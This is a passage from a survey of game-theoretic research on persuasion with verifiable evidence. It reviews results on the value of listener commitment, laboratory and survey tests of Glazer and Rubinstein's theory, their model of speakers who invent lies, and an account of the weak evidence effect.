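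Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, found that, with any number of actions, commitment and lotteries have no value if the listener's utility is a concave transformation of the speaker's. Roughly, each further unit of satisfaction for the speaker must add less to the listener's satisfaction than the one before, or take more away. Two actions always meet this condition, because two points can be joined by a straight line, which counts as concave. The three-action example violates it in state 1, where the listener's payoff goes from 0 to −1 to 1 as the action improves for the speaker. The condition would normally hold for an employer who wants to pay a worker as close as possible to what he is worth, however many salaries she can choose from.

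Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, explained this intuitively with a dean who has one post to allocate, which every department wants. Some departments present the same evidence in equilibrium, so the dean treats each as having the average value of that group. She would like to give the post more often to a department with above-average value, but that department also wants to stand out, so it must lack the evidence to do so. A below-average department may be hiding evidence, and the dean could commit to rewarding it for coming forward. But she wants that evidence so that she can give the department the post less often, and her only possible reward is to give it the post more often, so commitment does not help her.

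In the three-action example, the listener can reward the speaker for showing b with the middle action, which is also the action she wants to take in state 2. To make this reward attractive, she must threaten to respond to a in a way she would later regret.

Ben-Porath and colleagues' theorem allows several speakers, including some whose preferences may reverse depending on their private information. For example, some employees may want a task that others would rather avoid. But the theorem assumes that each speaker can present all his evidence at once. The speaker in the five-fact example cannot, so the theorem does not replace Proposition 3.

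Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, reports that Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2023) call a game "aligned" if, under the optimal rule, the listener is indifferent among all the speaker's best responses. Commitment has no value in such games, and the 2006 model is one of them. Once the producer has committed to inviting both hawkish and dovish candidates, she makes the same mistake whether a pretender sounds hawkish or dovish. His choice affects only what she believes afterwards, so he can choose in whatever way makes her willing to follow the rule. In the three-action example with the coin toss, the speaker in state 2 is also indifferent between the documents, but the listener is not, because she gets 1 if he shows b and an average of −1/2 if he shows a.

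Hancart proved more generally that if the speaker has finitely many strategies, commitment has no value whenever the listener's best attainable payoff changes continuously as she adjusts her rule near the optimum. The television example meets this condition. If the producer invites hawkish candidates 99 percent of the time instead of always, pretenders all talk like doves, but her error probability rises only from 0.3 to 0.302. In the three-action example, the payoff jumps. If the listener makes the high action slightly more likely than the low one after document a, the speaker switches to a in state 2, and her payoff falls from 0.8 to about −0.1. Alignment guarantees continuity, but Hancart also gives an example in which the listener is not indifferent among the speaker's best responses and commitment still has no value.

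Commitment can help even if every speaker ranks the actions in the same order. In another of Hancart's examples, two types of speaker both prefer higher actions, but one is more averse to risk, and only that cautious type has a certain document. The listener can commit to a safe middle action if she sees the document and to a lottery between the high and low actions if she doesn't. The cautious type then presents the document to avoid the lottery. Without commitment, the listener can do no better than take the same action whatever she sees.

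These results all concern the listener's commitment, but speakers may also benefit from being able to commit, especially if they want to inform as well as persuade. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) studies a speaker who knows several true anecdotes and can tell one. He wants the listener's action to reflect the facts, but with a shift towards his own preference. Without commitment, even a small difference in preferences can lead him to choose an extreme anecdote. The listener corrects for the bias, but extreme anecdotes are less precise, so both are worse off. If he could commit to a way of choosing, he would generally tell the most representative anecdote, however much their preferences differed.

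Kamenica and Lin's *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) links commitment to randomisation on the speaker's side too. With finitely many states and actions, and for all but exceptional preferences, a speaker who can commit to what he will reveal benefits from that ability if and only if he benefits from randomising.

### Laboratory tests

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested whether listeners without commitment do as well as the theory allows. Their experiment at the University of Nottingham had 540 participants, who each played 30 rounds of one version of a game. In each round, the speaker saw two cards numbered from 1 to 9. The listener wanted to accept if the cards added up to at least 11, or 9 in other sessions. The speaker made a claim about both cards and, in one version, then revealed one of them. An optimal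 rule is to accept if the revealed card is at least 7 when the required sum is 11, or at least 6 when it is 9.

The game also has much worse equilibria. When the required sum is 11, for example, speakers with good hands may reveal their lower card and those with bad hands their higher card. The listener then has no reason to accept any card, so speakers gain nothing by showing a different one. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

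| | Required sum of 11 | Required sum of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best uniform response to everyone | 56% | 66% |
| Actual decisions with claims only | 52% | 64% |
| Actual decisions with one card revealed | 77% | 83% |
| Best equilibrium with one card revealed | 81% | 89% |

Listeners fell significantly short of the best equilibrium but came much closer to it than to the worst. When the required sum was 11, speakers who claimed a good hand and held two different cards revealed the higher one 96 percent of the time. Listeners were less consistent, accepting more than 40 percent of truthfully reported sixes and only about two thirds of sevens. They would have done better by accepting exactly when the speaker claimed a good hand and revealed at least a 7, which is also an optimal rule with commitment. Against these speakers, they would have earned 99.4 percent of the highest possible payoff by following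 it.

In *Evidence Games*, Osun and Ozbay (2025) compared outcomes with and without commitment in a laboratory experiment. One player has evidence about the quality of his work and can disclose all, some or none of it, but cannot invent any. A second player sets his reward and wants it to match his true performance. In the version with commitment, she decides in advance how much she will pay for each possible disclosure, including silence. Theory predicts the same outcome in both versions, but in the laboratory commitment raised the average reward and made rewards more accurate.

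Osun and Ozbay attribute the difference to lying aversion, since some people disclose unfavourable evidence even when it costs them money. This undermines the argument about the dean, which assumes that a speaker will reveal bad news only if he gets at least as much as he would for hiding it. Someone who dislikes hiding it will accept a little less. If the listener commits to paying him slightly less for bad news than for silence, she learns the news and pays him closer to what his work is worth. Without commitment, she would pay only what his work was worth given the bad news, and if that were much less than the pay for silence, he might stay silent.

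## Does the model explain what people find persuasive?

Glazer and Rubinstein wanted to describe how a listener should decide, and also to help explain how people ordinarily interpret attempts to persuade them. As in their work on debates, they replaced Grice's cooperative principle with an imagined designer, who chooses the rules of interpretation that serve the listener best. They left open how real people came by their rules. In *Economics, Pragmatics and Seven Traps*, Rubinstein requires only that such explanations show that the rules people use share important features with the ones a designer would have chosen.

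The five-facts example shows how much such a rule can add to literal meaning. A literal listener finds every pair of supporting facts equally convincing, because the chance that at least one of the other three also supports the speaker is always 7/8. The optimal rule accepts only two facts from {1,2,3} or both from {4,5}. If both parties know this rule and the speaker cites facts 2 and 4, the listener can infer that he has no pair from the same group, since he would have cited it. Facts 2 and 4 are then his only support, so he should lose. He can cite a same-group pair in 20 of the 32 states, and in 16 of those at least three facts support him, so a listener who accepts such a pair is right to do so 80 percent of the time.

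### The card and exam surveys

Rubinstein reports two surveys of students and lecturers around the world that bear on this theory. In the first, a player holds two cards, one from each of two packs numbered 1 to 100. He wins a prize if he persuades the respondent that the cards add up to more than 100, but he can show only one. The respondent wins a prize for guessing correctly whether the sum is over 100. The player shows a 59.

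For the sum to be over 100, the hidden card must be at least 42. If the respondent ignores how the player chose which card to show, the probability is 59 percent, since 59 of the 100 cards in the pack are high enough. If she assumes that he showed his higher card, the hidden one lies between 1 and 59. Only 18 of those 59 cards are high enough, so the probability falls to about 31 percent. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 57 percent guessed that the sum was not over 100, and the rest guessed that it was.

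On its own, this majority is weak evidence of strategic thinking. The result would be the same if 14 percent of respondents reasoned strategically and the rest tossed a coin. Another version of the question makes that explanation less likely. Two people on the phone both want to know whether the sum is over 100, and the line goes dead just after one tells the other that one card is a 59. Rubinstein gives no percentage for this version, but he writes that the great majority guessed the sum was over 100. Respondents apparently interpreted the same card differently when the speaker had something to gain.

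The card game is almost the same as the two-tasks example, in which the listener should accept scores above two thirds, so here she should accept a card of 67 or more. Showing respondents a 59 separates people who would accept anything above 50 from more demanding ones, but it can't show whether the more demanding people would insist on 60, 67 or 90. It also can't distinguish the designer theory from ordinary strategic thinking, since anyone who realises that the player will show his higher card has reason to reject a 59.

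The second survey comes closer to what is distinctive about the theory. An exam has five questions, three on one page and two on another. About half of all candidates know the answer to each question, and knowing one answer does not make a candidate more likely to know another. The examiner wants to find out whether a candidate can answer at least three, but there is time for only two, and the candidate chooses which. Respondents compared a candidate who correctly answered one question from each page with a candidate who correctly answered two from the longer page. Under the optimal rule, the second candidate is more persuasive.

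Of 1,300 respondents, 28 percent gave the predicted answer, 19 percent preferred the candidate who answered one from each page, and more than half found the two equally persuasive. Among those who saw a difference, about 60 percent gave the predicted answer, too many to attribute to chance in a sample of this size. But if people generally followed the optimal rule, most would have seen a difference. Rubinstein accepts that the survey can be read either way.

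The majority's answer is also easy to defend. Choosing questions from different pages is an admission only if the candidate expected the examiner to prefer two from the same page. If he picked at random from the questions he could answer, the examiner should treat both kinds of pair alike.

Rubinstein himself questions how well the few hundred students in the surveys represent the general population. He also points out that he is trying to persuade his readers and could have left out unfavourable results. By the logic of the 59 card, readers should suspect that he has shown them his best evidence, although he did report the mixed result of the exam survey. When he discusses who the designer is supposed to be, he admits that "we are not really sure what we are doing".

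### Choosing among equally good rules

There are ten equally good ways to divide the five facts into three and two, and the speaker and listener must have the same one in mind. If the speaker doesn't know which division the listener is using and cites two of his supporting facts at random, they will belong to the same group only 40 percent of the time. The listener then turns away many speakers she should accept, and her error probability rises from 12.5 percent to 42.5 percent. She would do better to accept any two supporting facts, which gives an error probability of about 31 percent.

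The rule therefore needs a prominent division, such as the one between three men and two women or between the two pages of the exam. This requirement makes the theory narrower but easier to test. Other natural divisions may be less useful. With four men and one woman, a listener who requires two opinions from the same sex makes six mistakes instead of four, because she wrongly accepts whenever the speaker's only supporters are two men.

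People must also be able to state the rule in ordinary language. Rubinstein makes this point with the debate over education in the world's capitals, where the natural terms are Far Eastern cities (Bangkok and Manila) and other cities (Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City). The best debate rule makes three mistakes, but nobody could state it in these terms. They could state a rule that a debater must answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the region, but that rule makes seven mistakes. The first speaker wrongly wins if only Bangkok and Manila support him, and wrongly loses in the six states where exactly one Far Eastern city and two others support him. A rule that requires a single speaker to present two cities from the same group makes only four mistakes. Rubinstein's finding that the listener does best when an opponent can reply therefore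 depends on the language available for stating the rules.

The logician Johan van Benthem, in comments printed in Rubinstein's book, had trouble finding a clear conclusion about the cities, because the conclusion seemed to depend on the rules of the debate. He thought this might not be a problem, since if two replies are equally informative but one is more persuasive, some unstated convention must explain the difference. He liked this kind of analysis, but wondered whether the conventions of language have deep explanations, since languages developed through a long history full of accidents.

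Lipman (1999) distinguished two kinds of explanation in *Comments on Rubinstein's Economics and Language*. One uses equilibrium to explain what a statement means. If speakers make the statement only in certain situations, it means that one of those situations holds. The other uses optimal design to explain why a language has the form it does, by assuming that it conveys as much information as possible within some limit on complexity, such as a listener who can process only two pieces of evidence.

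Equilibrium explains why, once everyone expects speakers to cite a same-group pair if they can, citing facts 2 and 4 amounts to admitting that they can't. It doesn't explain where that expectation comes from. Optimal design gives a reason for the expectation, but doesn't explain how people would come to have it. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule is credible, so the two explanations are compatible, but worse equilibria can also exist. Tilman Börgers, another economist who commented on the book, had reservations about the assumption that language develops to be useful to society.

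Lipman also noticed a possible circularity in which people build their language around the distinctions they find useful, while their existing language affects how they see the world. The groupings that make a persuasion rule workable could depend on language in the same way.

Rubinstein does not think a model has to make successful predictions or be tested empirically. In *Economics and Language*, he describes economic theory as a way to understand the arguments people use, a much more modest aim than giving practical advice. In *A ninny, an idiot and an economic theorist*, Rubinstein (2026) compares a model to a story and says readers should judge it by qualities such as beauty, originality and relevance.

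However, some of the claims about persuasion are plainly empirical. In the 2006 paper, Glazer and Rubinstein hope to find a uniform principle that guides how people interpret persuasive statements. In *Economics, Pragmatics and Seven Traps*, Rubinstein writes that if the approach is right, the same-group rule should appear where there is a clear division into three and two. The exam survey gave this expectation only limited support.

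### Speakers who can lie

In the 2006 model, the speaker can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012) studies a speaker who can say anything but isn't very good at inventing lies. It begins with a true story about a full bar in Tel Aviv. The hostess told a would-be customer that he could get in only if he was meeting a friend already inside. He said that he was, a lie he wouldn't have known to tell without her explanation.

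In the model, the listener announces a "codex", a list of if-then rules that the speaker's answers must satisfy. The speaker first checks whether his true answers satisfy it. If they don't, he finds a rule they break and changes an answer as that rule requires. If the new answers still break a rule, he goes back to the truth and tries another change. If no change works, he tells the truth and fails.

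The wording of the codex therefore matters. Suppose an employer wants people who have the same attitude, positive or negative, to three scenarios. If she says that the second and third answers must match the first, every candidate can see how to pass. She can instead arrange the scenarios in a circle and say that whenever two consecutive answers differ, the next answer must match the second of them. Both versions accept only answers that are all positive or all negative. But suppose a candidate's true answers are positive, negative, negative. His third and first answers are consecutive in the circle and differ, so his second must match his first. If he changes it, his answers become positive, positive, negative, which break the rule at another point in the circle, and he fails. The codex directs every inconsistent candidate to another inconsistent set of answers, in what Glazer and Rubinstein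 call a "circle of lies".

Glazer and Rubinstein proved that a codex can accept all deserving speakers, without requiring any of them to lie, and reject everyone else exactly when every connected group of undeserving sets of answers contains a closed loop. Two sets are linked if they differ in only one answer. If the condition fails, the listener may have to let some deserving speakers lie. For example, if she wants people who agree with her on at least two of three issues, she can require agreement on all three and word the rules so that people who agree on two can see how to exaggerate. But with three yes-or-no questions, no codex can select exactly the people whose true answers include one "yes".

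Glazer and Rubinstein tested the model online with people from more than 30 countries who had taken a course in game theory. The subjects first said whether they usually went to bed before midnight, whether they preferred cheesecake or chocolate cake, and whether they were born on an odd or even day. They then saw a codex of six rules and answered again, knowing that nobody could check their answers. Two of the eight possible sets of answers satisfied the codex, and subjects who gave either one could enter a lottery for $100. The table shows success rates in three experiments, each with a different codex.

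| Codex | True answers pass | Rules lead to a passing lie | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% of 104 | 54% of 180 | 36% of 261 |
| Second | 88% of 52 | 63% of 123 | 45% of 65 |
| Third | 81% of 26 | No such subjects | 34% of 100 |

The model predicts that everyone in the first two groups will succeed and nobody in the third will. The actual results were less extreme, but the groups came in the expected order. People in the third group did only somewhat better than the 25 percent success rate of random answers. With the first codex, successful subjects in the third group took a median of 317 seconds, compared with 157 in the second and 125 in the first.

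The subjects' choice of lie also supports the model. Of the 97 people in the second group who passed the first codex, 68 percent gave the answers its rules led to, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had chosen randomly between the two passing sets. Some people in the third group could have passed by changing one answer, but they succeeded no more often than the rest, so being close to a passing set didn't help without guidance from the rules. However, these results concern how speakers construct lies and don't show how listeners interpret evidence.

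### Persuasion in game-theoretic pragmatics

Game theorists who study pragmatics have mostly worked on the kind of conversation Grice had in mind. Benz, Jäger and van Rooij included Glazer and Rubinstein's note on debates in their collection *Game Theory and Pragmatics* (2006), but Benz and Stevens's survey, *Game Theoretic Approaches to Pragmatics* (2018), concentrates on how listeners resolve ambiguities and draw conversational implicatures. For instance, de Jager and van Rooij's *Explaining Quantity Implicatures* uses signalling games to derive inferences from what a speaker could have said but didn't, such as "not all" from "some".

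Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, combined informative and persuasive speakers in one model to explain why a weak argument can make people believe its conclusion less. For example, jurors may become more inclined to think a defendant innocent if the prosecutor calls only one witness, who has only circumstantial evidence.

In their model, the speaker knows the true state w but wants the listener to believe w*. The value he places on an utterance u is

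U = ln P₀(w | u) + β ln P₀(w* | u),

where P₀ is the belief of a literal listener, who takes u at face value. The first term rewards him for informing her of the truth, and the second for persuading her of what he wants. If β is zero, he only wants to inform, as in a Gricean conversation. The higher β is, the more he cares about persuasion. He is more likely to choose utterances with a higher U, and the actual listener uses Bayes' rule to work out what his choice reveals. If she would expect him to show strong evidence whenever he had it, weak evidence suggests that he had nothing better.

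In Barnett and colleagues' model, the speaker chooses his words as if the listener took them literally, whereas Glazer and Rubinstein's speaker knows the rule the listener will use to judge him. Barnett and colleagues' model also has no designer who chooses how listeners interpret evidence.

They tested their account with a game called the Stick Contest. Five hidden sticks are each between 1 and 9 inches long, and a judge must decide whether their average length is above or below 5 inches. One contestant wants her to say "longer" and the other "shorter", and each can show her one stick. The 723 participants first said which stick each contestant would show from a set measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches. They then acted as judges, giving their opinion on a sliding scale after seeing a stick. Unlike a pair of facts in the five-facts example, a stick has an obvious strength as evidence, so participants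 needed no convention about which one a persuader ought to show.

About two thirds of the participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these people saw a weak stick (6 inches from the "longer" side or 4 inches from the "shorter" side), it backfired, and their average rating was 34.7, where 50 was neutral and lower ratings went against the contestant. Weak sticks had almost no effect on the other third, whose average rating was 50.1. A model that allowed for both kinds of listener fitted the judgments better than earlier accounts in which people ignore the speaker's motives.

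Even the sceptical participants were less sceptical than they could have been. If any length between 1 and 9 inches is equally likely and the "longer" contestant always shows his longest stick, then when he shows 6 inches the other four are shorter, and the probability that the average is above 5 inches is 1/24, or about 4 percent. A judge who ignored his motives would put it at about 58 percent. The experiment also measured participants' expectations without manipulating them, so people who thought harder about the game may simply have been more likely both to expect strong evidence and to distrust weak evidence.
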